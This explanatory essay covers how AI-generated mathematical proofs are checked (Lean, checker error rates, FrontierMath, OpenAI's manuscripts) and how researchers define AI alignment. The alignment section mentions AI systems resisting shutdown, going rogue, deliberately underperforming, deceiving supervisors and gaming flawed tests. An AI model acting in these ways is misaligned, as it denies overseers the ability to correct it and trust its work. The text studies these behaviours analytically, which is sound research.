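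People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledges that Lean surely contains bugs, but expects them to let a false proof through only very rarely. One safeguard is to run a proof through several independently written checkers. The timeline on Lean's website lists a public comparison of such checkers that began in 2026.

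### How good a checker has to be

Suppose an AI system makes many attempts at a problem. Let p be the share of attempts that are right and f the share of wrong attempts that the checker passes, and suppose for now that right answers always pass. Then a share p of all attempts is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

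p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If each attempt has probability p = 0.001 of being right, about 100 of 100,000 attempts are right and 99,900 are wrong. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, all the accepted answers are right. If it accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, it accepts about 100 wrong answers alongside the 100 right ones, so about half the accepted answers are wrong. If it accepts one in a hundred, it accepts about 999 wrong answers, and only about 9 per cent of the accepted answers are right.

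| Share of attempts that are right (p) | f = 0 | f = 0.1% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100% | 1% | 0.1% |

A checker that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be useless for hard ones. If only one in 1,000 proposed answers is right (p = 0.001), then for 99 per cent of accepted answers to be right, the rate f at which the checker accepts wrong answers has to be about one in 100,000. Few human referees could claim an error rate that low, and hardly any have measured theirs.

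Making more attempts does not reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With p = 0.001, a thousand attempts have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one right answer, and five thousand have a 99 per cent chance, but the number of wrong answers accepted grows in proportion to the number of attempts. If developers then train the system on accepted answers, it learns the errors that the checker misses, so f is likely to rise. The formula treats f as fixed, which makes it too optimistic about a system trained this way.

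Real checkers also reject some right answers. If only a share r of right answers pass, p in the formula becomes pr in both the numerator and the denominator. When f is zero, a low r doesn't make the accepted answers any less reliable, but the system needs more attempts. This is roughly the case with Lean, which accepts hardly any wrong proofs, though a system may find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about unit distances that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Epoch AI notes that the written proof is 18 pages long, whereas a later Lean version is 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof cites a deep theorem that Mathlib did not yet contain.

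### Test suites and measurements

Engineers seldom have a proof to check, but they can often run a candidate solution and measure it. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a person supplies a program to improve and a second program that scores each version. Language models propose changes to the code, the scoring program runs every version, and the better ones become the starting point for the next round. The scoring program is a comparator in Minsky's sense, since it ranks attempts but does not determine when to stop.

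For some of AlphaEvolve's tasks, the check is as exact as a proof. One such task was to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (tables) of complex numbers with as few multiplications as possible. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48. Anyone can confirm this by expanding the 48 products and comparing the result with the definition of matrix multiplication.

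Tests of ordinary software are weaker. A program that sorts a thousand test lists correctly may still crash on an empty one. A speed measurement covers only the machine and workload the engineers chose, and a clever search can exploit any difference between those and real use. So f is above zero and depends on how thorough the tests are.

Some open problems in mathematics are like engineering in this respect, because the solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to test. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. According to the conjecture, if a certain determinant of a polynomial map is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map can undo the map. To check a counterexample, one works out the determinant and finds two points that the map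 sends to the same place.

Epoch AI built an earlier benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, from questions of this sort. Its mathematicians write a separate checking program for each problem, which has been laborious and error-prone. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs could not detect correct solutions reliably enough. Some programs check only for strong numerical evidence, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that an accepted solution counts towards the headline score only after a mathematician has confirmed it. A system could also search indefinitely for an object that does not exist, and Epoch estimates that this is the case for 10 to 40 per cent of the problems. A conjecture stated in Lean avoids this difficulty because a system can instead prove that the conjecture is false.

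### What AI systems had solved by late 2026

Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's original problems for Epoch AI, and each has a definite answer that a program can compare with the author's. In July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems then in Tier 4, the hardest group. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43. The corrections cannot account for most of the rise.

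Somebody already knew the answers to those problems. Open problems are a harder test, and early claims about them were often wrong. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by Erdős, who left more than a thousand. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found solutions other people had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, had listed them as open only because he did not know of a solution. Finding the solutions was still useful. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that turned out to have known solutions, one of them in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

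The same confusion affects larger surveys. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system screened 700 conjectures marked open on Bloom's site and human experts evaluated its output. The experts judged that it had resolved 13, of which five solutions seemed to be new and eight were already in the literature. Thirteen out of 700 is not a success rate, because it mixes solving problems with finding existing solutions, and nobody had established that all 700 were really open. Lean does not help here, because it can verify that a proof is correct but not that it is new.

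GPT-5's results on new conjectures were more modest. *Gödel Test* (Feldman and Karbasi, 2025) gave it five unpublished conjectures in combinatorial optimisation, with one or two background papers for each. It produced nearly correct solutions to the three easier ones, and for one of these it refuted the expected result and proved a different guarantee. It failed on a problem that required combining two papers. On the last, it proposed the algorithm Feldman and Karbasi had in mind but analysed it incorrectly. Such an answer is dangerous without a formal check, because a reader who recognises the right algorithm may well accept the faulty analysis too. Nearly correct proofs cause a similar problem, because finding the gap takes an expert.

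The claims became firmer from January 2026. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, produced what *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes as the first recognised solution of an Erdős problem by an AI system working on its own, with no earlier solution found in the literature. Aristotle also solved eight problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions in group theory. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) says that the choice of problems favoured those whose concepts were already in Mathlib. When Mathlib lacks the concepts, somebody has to write the definitions first, which can take a lot of work even if the mathematics is easy.

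*OEIS Open* (2026) reports that AI systems resolved 147 of the 492 conjectures about integer sequences in its Lean benchmark, with a budget of $50 per conjecture. Tests on a random subset suggest that the best models would resolve about 216 at $200 per conjecture. Each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, the solve rate rose by roughly the same amount, so further gains would quickly become expensive. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that nobody knows how much these conjectures matter to mathematics.

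For their own benchmark, Bloom picked 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that would each merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved them. Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other four resolved none. If each of Astra's 68 attempts used the full $300, the cost was roughly $10,000 per solution.

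Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it resolved five of the conjectures at least once. The whole effort cost over $220,000. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, another in all four, and three more in only some attempts. It tried 56 others two to five times each and failed in all 172 attempts. So p varies widely from problem to problem, and a single success rate for "hard mathematics" hides this variation. Lean checked the proofs, so nobody had to read the failed ones.

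One of the five is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems, from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with n members must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, however small a fraction one picks, some such set has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The proof does not show how large n must be. Bloom found it more natural to restate the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. He and Adamczewski describe the five proofs as certainly correct but not yet properly digested.

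Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release that month.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI selected them after giving the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI did not publish its prompts.

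About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If every family has one main result, around 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not. When a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, and that the result is new and interesting. Without one, somebody must also read the argument line by line before trusting the result.

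OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised fourteen others. Together these make up 2.4 per cent of the release, which is a minimum for the share with problems because hardly anyone had read the rest by then. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, citing *Scientific American*.

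Outside checks since then have been partial. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but expects errors too, perhaps serious ones, and worries most about the manuscripts without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed on. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The mathematician Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified results first.

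Readability is a separate obstacle. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The writer also asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence either way, because nobody knows how often ChatGPT misjudges such proofs. An AI judge with an unknown f cannot replace Lean.

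In November 2026, it was still unclear whether the results in most manuscripts without a Lean proof were correct. It was also unclear whether a proof that OpenAI announced on 26 October is correct. The proof concerns the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the committee of five physicists in charge of it wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

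### When the statement is wrong

Suppose someone translates Goldbach's conjecture into Lean and forgets the condition that n is greater than 2. The formal statement is false, because 2 is even but is not the sum of two primes. An AI system could refute it in a few lines, and Lean would rightly accept the refutation, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open. Lean's conventions make such mistakes easy. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers and 1/0 equals 0, so a formula can mean something different there than it does on paper.

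Often the problem statement itself is faulty. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* reports that the model found a misprint in the statement of problem 1041 on Bloom's website. Problem 728 was so vague that mathematicians could not be sure what Erdős had meant, so when Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof on 4 January 2026, its status was unclear. Two days later, once an interpretation had emerged, Aristotle produced a formal proof that built on an answer from GPT-5.2 Pro, and mathematicians counted the problem as solved.

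The answer to Problem 741 depends on what "density" means. The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the share of numbers up to N belonging to the set approaches as N grows. For some sets this share keeps rising and falling instead of settling, and mathematicians can then use the upper density, the highest level it keeps approaching, or the lower density, the lowest such level. A proof-search system that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran on Erdős's problems disproved the conjecture for density in the exact sense and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density is still open. The problem clearly fails the condition, adapted from Hadamard, that a slight rewording should not produce a very different answer.

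That project's score depends on how one counts such cases. The system resolved nine of 353 formal statements, and all nine proofs passed the check. The nine statements belonged to seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom count only four as unambiguously resolved. In one of the others, the system settled two of three parts. In another, it settled a variant that Erdős had also posed, but the main problem remained open.

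People also had to make choices to turn the 68 conjectures into a benchmark. When Erdős left several possible questions, Bloom picked one that captured the spirit of the problem, usually the hardest. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, unless the usual axioms of mathematics cannot decide it. A system can only prove or disprove a statement, so Bloom and Adamczewski replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number. For 50 of the 68, the statements came from *Formal Conjectures*, a public Lean library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI systems drafted the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each draft, though Epoch AI says that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

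Errors in benchmarks with known answers are common as well. Specialists wrote the problems in FrontierMath, yet the corrected version that Epoch AI published in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 per cent of them. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives AI systems bug reports from real software projects and runs tests on their repairs. OpenAI examined 138 of the problems and found that flawed tests rejected correct repairs in at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent). For example, a test may require a function name that the bug report never mentions. OpenAI chose these problems because models often failed them, so the rate among the others may well be lower. An OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark, found flaws in about 30 per cent of the tasks.

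These flaws lower r, the share of right answers that pass, so a low score may reflect bad tests rather than bad programming. They also cause a problem for developers who train on such tests, because a system can gain more by guessing what the tests will accept than by repairing the software well.

Another worry is that a formal proof may not match the written proof it is meant to support. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down, with a Lean version to support it. Whether they can is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took 88 hours to find the solution, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes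 lost in translation*, compared the written paper with the Lean code and found that they do not contain the same proof.

One lemma in the written paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5. The two versions also sum different series to reach their bounds. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different estimate by a substantially different argument.

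A simpler example from Bastounis and colleagues shows how this can happen. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it did not show that the user's argument was right.

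Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error, and Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its model may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to mathematicians who hope to learn from the paper, because its intermediate steps have not been formally checked and later work may rely on them.

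They also argue that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, and that the task is in general even harder than the halting problem. As with the halting problem, this rules out only a method that works in every case. People can compare a single formal statement with its original, as Bloom did for 18 conjectures, but comparing a whole Lean proof with a written one is much harder when the proof runs to a million lines.

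It would help if each result came with a readable proof that people know matches the formal one. *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company Axiom aims for this by pairing Lean proofs with papers that it submits to journals. Readers can then see what a theorem claims and which ideas make it true, and they are more likely to notice if it is not the theorem they wanted.

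A checker therefore guarantees that an answer satisfies the formal statement, but people must still judge whether the statement captures the question behind it. This is easiest in mathematics, where the definitions are old and a statement may fit on one line. Even there, the mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says he often finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them.

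## How has the alignment problem been defined?

Nobody has defined AI alignment as exactly as mathematicians can state Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. Researchers who define it in words disagree about which system has to be aligned, with whom or what, and whether to judge it by its motives, its behaviour or its effects. A few have written exact definitions in mathematical notation, but each contains a symbol for something nobody knows how to specify.

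### Trying to do what someone wants

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines an AI system as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Researchers usually call this intent alignment. Suppose an assistant believes that his employer likes apples and buys her some, when she prefers oranges. He was trying to get what she wanted, so he is aligned with her despite the mistake. Learning more about her tastes would make him a better assistant, but no more aligned. An aligned AI system could make far worse mistakes, such as building a successor that is not aligned.

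Suppose a different assistant buys apples because the shop pays him a commission. He comes back with the same bag, so his employer cannot tell which kind of assistant she has. She could mention that she prefers oranges and see what he buys next week, but that will not work if he realises she is checking. Another assistant might do exactly as he is told only because he is well paid. He fits the definition because he is trying to do what his employer wants, but she cannot count on him if somebody else offers more.

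Christiano admits that his definition is extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what it means for an AI system to try to do something. What the system's training rewarded does not settle this, since evolution selected humans for having descendants, and most people do not try to have as many as possible. He thinks "what the person wants" is even more of a problem, and counts clarifying it as part of the work of alignment.

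### Producing good outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, defines the field more broadly as the study of how to develop very advanced machine intelligences so that running them leads to good outcomes. He uses "alignment" to suggest pointing an AI system in a direction, as engineers have to point a rocket once they have built it. He treats "good" as a placeholder for complicated ideas that people are still debating.

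This definition covers problems that Christiano's leaves out. An AI system might try to help people and still damage their values, for example by giving them entertainment they cannot resist or persuasive but wrong arguments. Christiano objects that this definition is too broad. A system that predicts the world more accurately will usually produce better outcomes, so research that only makes AI more capable would count as alignment research.

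It is also unclear when to judge the outcomes. Suppose an AI system manages a country's fisheries exactly as instructed, catches rise for ten years, and then the fish stocks collapse. Judged by outcomes, the system was aligned in year ten and misaligned in year twenty, although it did the same thing throughout. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of misalignment, departing from a target and producing harmful results, and recommends judging systems against targets that people fix in advance. Otherwise, people can decide after an accident what the system was supposed to do.

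### Carlsmith's four conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, describes what would have to happen for people to have solved it. His definition concerns superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is vastly better than human experts at almost any cognitive task, and it has four conditions:

- Safety: humanity has not lost control to rogue AI systems. A system goes rogue if it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, for example by resisting shutdown.
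- Benefits: people have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, whether or not they choose to use them.
- Creation: people have built superintelligent AI agents.
- Elicitation: people can safely get these agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

In Carlsmith's terms, people "avoid" the problem if they never build such agents, and "handle" it if they build them but can safely use them only for a few tasks, such as mathematics. Either result might be good enough, since weaker or narrower AI systems might supply most of the benefits.

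Carlsmith deliberately does not require permanent safety, methods that would work for the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, or AI systems that share all the values people would hold after ideal reflection. He reasons that people who had met his four conditions would have superintelligent help with whatever remained. His definition doesn't require safety in the near future either, so one company could solve the alignment problem the day before another company's AI system takes over the world.

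The definition depends on what people intended, which is sometimes unclear. Suppose a company's written rules imply that its AI system should lie about its own safety to someone it believes is a terrorist, but the writers never considered this case. It is hard to say whether they intended the lie. But if the rules accidentally implied that the system should kill everyone, the writers clearly did not intend that. Carlsmith argues that ruling out such flagrant cases achieves most of what is needed, though he accepts that some unclear cases may matter a great deal.

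Readers of an earlier version, *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, also argued about which of a person's intentions count, their present ones or the ones they would have after long reflection. One commenter says his intent is to keep the money in his bank account, even if a good argument might eventually persuade him to give it away. An AI system that served his present wishes would leave the money alone, while one that served his considered values might not.

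Carlsmith's conditions are harder to test for than to state. He expects most losses of control to be obvious, but by then it would be too late to respond. Testing for elicitation requires comparing a system's performance with the best it could do, and a system that deliberately underperforms hides the difference.

### Aiming a system and choosing its aims

Part of the disagreement disappears if we separate the problem of choosing an aim for a system from the problem of making the system pursue it. Christiano's definition covers the second problem, and he says it excludes deciding which thing is right. Yudkowsky's covers both. Carlsmith's is mostly about the second. Under his definition, if a doomsday cult builds an AI system to destroy the world and it does so, the system has not gone rogue, because its designers got what they intended.

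Aiming looks easier to test, because testers can pick aims that are easy to check. They can tell a system to build a tower of blocks or sort a list, then change the instructions and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Passing such tests doesn't prove that the system would follow instructions equally well when nobody can check the result.

Even with this split, researchers disagree about what they are trying to align. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, group the literature under three ideals. Under "task reliability", a system must perform particular tasks as its developers intend, so a model that makes factual errors is misaligned to that extent. (Christiano would say it is only less competent.) Under "social judiciousness", alignment depends on how AI systems affect the society that uses them. A video recommender might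 maximise clicks exactly as its designers wanted and still be misaligned because it divides people. Under "takeover avoidance", a future system must not pursue a goal that would lead it to seize power.

Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals can conflict. Making a model less likely to state falsehoods helps with the first and often the second. Someone worried about takeover may object that a model with a more accurate picture of its situation would also be better at deceiving the people who supervise it. The strength of this objection depends on how likely one thinks takeover is, but it means that a result can count as progress on alignment under one definition and as a setback under another.

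*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment as a class of problems and takes their common structure from economics, where a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent to act for them. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that developers use in training. This definition fits machine learning well, but it assumes a true objective exists.

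| Definition | What it takes as given | How one would test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment (Christiano) | The system has motives, and the person wants something definite | Find out why the system acts as it does |
| Good outcomes (Yudkowsky) | A standard of what is good | Run the system and judge the results |
| Safety, benefits, creation and elicitation (Carlsmith) | What users and designers intended, at least in clear cases | Look for rogue behaviour, and compare the system's work with the best it could do |
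| Closing the gap between proxy and true objective (*Alignment via Generalization*) | A true objective | Compare the two in cases where people can measure both |
| Task reliability (Jha and colleagues) | The developers' intentions for each task | Measure performance on the task |
| Social judiciousness (Jha and colleagues) | A view about which social trends are bad | Study the effects of the system in use |
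| Takeover avoidance (Jha and colleagues) | The system is working towards some goal | Find out what the goal is, though the system may have reason to hide it |

Only task reliability has tests that researchers can run today without much argument about what the results mean. Even those tests can be faulty, as OpenAI found in its audits of coding benchmarks.

### What a problem takes for granted

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that alignment is hard to define because a goal makes sense only if certain patterns exist in the world. His example is a farmer who wants his new hen to be third in the flock's pecking order. Hens form such an order if, whenever hen A pecks hen B and B pecks C, A also pecks C and C does not peck A. Real hens more or less do this. If three hens instead pecked in a circle, with A pecking B, B pecking C and C pecking A, each would peck one hen and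 be pecked by one. None of them would be third, so the farmer's goal would be meaningless.

A goal can also make partial sense. If a flock of six has a clear first, second and last hen, but the other three peck in a circle, the farmer can ask for a hen to be second but not third. Wentworth is not worried by occasional exceptions, since a pattern can be real without being perfect. If there is no pecking order at all, the farmer can try to create one or go back to his reason for wanting third place. If he wanted to protect the hen from bullying, for example, he could give her a separate coop.

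Wentworth thinks that the problem of aligning a general AI system with a person's values makes sense only if the following patterns exist:

- Some things look as if something has optimised them for a goal. If pieces of driftwood fit together into a perfect sphere, for example, the shortest description of them is that somebody or something shaped them to do so.
- Some systems are agents, which act differently in different circumstances to bring about the same result. A thermostat is a very simple one.
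- Some agents are generally intelligent, meaning that they can solve a very wide range of new problems as they come up.
- People have values that differ from what they say they want, what they choose and what gives them pleasure. Wentworth's best guess is that the brain treats pleasure and pain as evidence about what is valuable. This would explain how people can enjoy a new invention such as a sports car but avoid heroin, which they know would feel good.

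He is confident that the first three exist and less sure about the last. If human minds do not work roughly like this, he thinks it probably makes no sense to talk about human values in the way he means. He considers only one person's values and leaves aside how to combine those of several people.

Even where he is confident that a pattern exists, Wentworth thinks nobody can yet describe it exactly. Among the questions he calls open are:

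- What are the signs that something has optimised an object or a system, and how much imperfection should we allow?
- What kind of thing is a goal? It might be about the state of the world, or about concepts in somebody's mind.
- Where does an agent end and its surroundings begin?
- What makes part of a larger task a separate problem that an agent can solve on its own?

He also notes that the same behaviour usually fits several goals, though watching an agent in more varied conditions narrows them down.

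One consequence, Wentworth argues, is that a language model on its own is usually neither aligned nor misaligned, because it only makes predictions or plans. It makes sense to ask whether the model is aligned once someone has connected it to users or tools and given it a task, and the answer may depend on how they did this. So a researcher who wants to know whether a new model is aligned may first have to specify the product it is used in.

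Similar assumptions apply to more modest targets. Some researchers would settle for corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI system accepts correction from people and doesn't deceive them. Christiano suspects that this is a distinct kind of behaviour, and illustrates this with a cleaner who breaks a valuable vase. The owner will be fairly satisfied if he tells her, angry if he hides the pieces badly, and entirely satisfied if he buys an identical vase and lies so well that she never notices. Honesty and perfect deception therefore both earn good ratings, and everything in between earns bad ones. If that is generally true, "corrigible" describes one of two separate groups of behaviour, and small errors in defining it should not matter much. If many slightly deceptive behaviours also earned good ratings, people would have to decide where corrigibility ends.

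Wentworth does not conclude that people must measure all of this before they talk about alignment. Farmers talked about pecking orders for centuries before anyone studied them, and they were right. That is a fair reply to someone who rejects any concept that lacks a formal definition. But farmers could check their beliefs by watching the hens, and it is much less clear what observations would test a belief about somebody's values.

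### A verifier that judges whole histories

Formal definitions make the assumptions in a statement of the problem easier to see. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, start from an AI system that learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The danger is that the reward leaves something out. In their example, developers reward a fleet of self-driving cars for avoiding accidents, driving at the legal speed and driving smoothly, but not for carrying passengers. One day all the cars stop, the passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive off empty at the legal speed.

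The definition has three steps:

1. An alignment verifier is a function V that takes a sequence of states of the world and returns 1 if the sequence is in line with human interests and 0 if it isn't.
2. A system's way of acting makes some sequences more likely than others. It is δ-aligned if the probability that V returns 1 is at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.001, for example, at most one sequence in a thousand goes against human interests.
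3. A reward is (ε, δ)-aligned if every way of acting that comes within ε of the highest possible expected reward is δ-aligned.

The third step evaluates the reward rather than one particular system. Suppose there are only three ways of acting. The best earns 10 and never leads to a catastrophe, the second earns 9.9 and leads to a catastrophe 20 per cent of the time, and the last earns 5. With ε = 0, only the best one counts, so the reward is (0, 0)-aligned. But training rarely finds the exact best, so this reward can still be dangerous in practice. If we allow a shortfall of ε = 0.1, the second way of acting counts too, and the reward is aligned only for δ of 0.2 or more.

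This definition is exact, but it assumes that V exists. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if developers had V as a computer program, the problem would be almost trivial. They could subtract a huge penalty from the reward whenever V returned 0, and the system would learn to avoid those sequences. But people have only an intuitive idea of V and cannot write it down. The definition also requires V to give a yes or no for every possible history of the world, which assumes that people could agree on the answers.

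If developers train the system in a simulator, one possible solution is for a person to do V's job by watching samples of what the system does there. If more than a share δ of the simulated sequences are bad, the probability that m random samples all look fine is less than (1 − δ)^m, which is at most e^(−δm). To keep this probability to at most 5 per cent with δ = 0.001, the person has to watch at least ln(20)/0.001, or about 3,000, samples. If δ is one in a million, the person has to watch about three million.

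This works only if the person can always recognise a bad sequence, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the human validator assumption. In their example of how it can fail, a chatbot rewarded for making people happy discovers that less intelligent people tend to be happier, and its conversations slowly make its users less intelligent. More samples would not help, because a person watching the conversations would not notice the problem and would approve every one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave open when the assumption holds, but expect it to hold only for narrow applications.

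They also think their own definition covers too much. If self-driving cars work perfectly and professional drivers lose their jobs and riot, V returns 0, though the cars did nothing wrong. So they propose judging a system only by what it does inside a simulator. They then prove that "learning from data", in which a system trains on a fixed set of examples, is always safe in this sense if the examples are safe. The proof is short because the verifier checks only the examples, not the system's answers. The theorem is not very reassuring, since a language model trained on harmless text would pass whatever it wrote. The narrower definition also excludes social harms like the riots, which are much of what people worry about.

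### A game in which the robot doesn't know the aim

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define alignment without a verifier. They describe a game, now often called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in turn or together and receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ, a number or list of numbers that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts out knowing only how likely each value is and has to learn more from what the human does. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected reward.

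In one of their examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items, in any combination. Then the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips to staples. If she considers only her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. From this the robot learns only that θ is above 0.5. If it started out considering every value of θ equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 90 × 0.52 = 46.8 to her. She would have preferred 50 of each, worth 50. If they both understand that she makes one of each when she is nearly indifferent, she can make one of each, worth 1, and the robot will make 50 of each. She loses 0.04 on her own work but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

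The example shows why the game improves on having a robot watch people and copy their goals. People have a reason to teach, and the robot has a reason to ask questions, because both want the same thing. The robot also doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own, so if it learns that she wants coffee, it wants her to have coffee.

The definition from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues puts the unclear part of alignment inside θ, the parameters of the human's reward function. It assumes that a person has a fixed set of wants, that she knows them from the start, and that everyone knows the set of possible wants. These assumptions rule out Meno's difficulty, that people may not know what they are looking for. The definition also gives the robot the same reward as the human, so the problem of getting the system to pursue the intended goal does not arise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge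 this. They compare alignment with an employer's difficulties with employees, and write that in AI the problem comes entirely from the robot's lack of information, because anyone who knew the right reward function could program it in. Someone who worries that training might give an AI system different goals from the ones its developers specified would not accept that claim.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

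If people cannot write down what they want, an AI system might work it out from what they do. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this as inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of finding the reward function that someone's behaviour maximises. The problem is ill posed in Hadamard's sense because many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

The simplest solution is a reward of zero for everything. All ways of acting then earn a total of zero, so they are all optimal, including whatever the person did. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions this trivial reward as one of many that explain the same behaviour.

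In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined a different ambiguity, which concerns how competent people are. Someone who always chooses the option with the highest value of R makes the same choices as someone who always chooses the option with the lowest value of −R. If a woman eats lunch every day, an observer could conclude that she likes food, or that she hates it and always chooses what she wants least. We reject the second explanation because we assume that people are more or less competent, not because of anything she does. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help much, because the two differ only by a couple of minus signs.

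The assumption of competence also cannot be exactly right, since people make mistakes. A smoker who buys cigarettes every day may want to smoke, or she may be trying and failing to stop. Her purchases look the same in both cases, and an AI system meant to help her has to know which it is.

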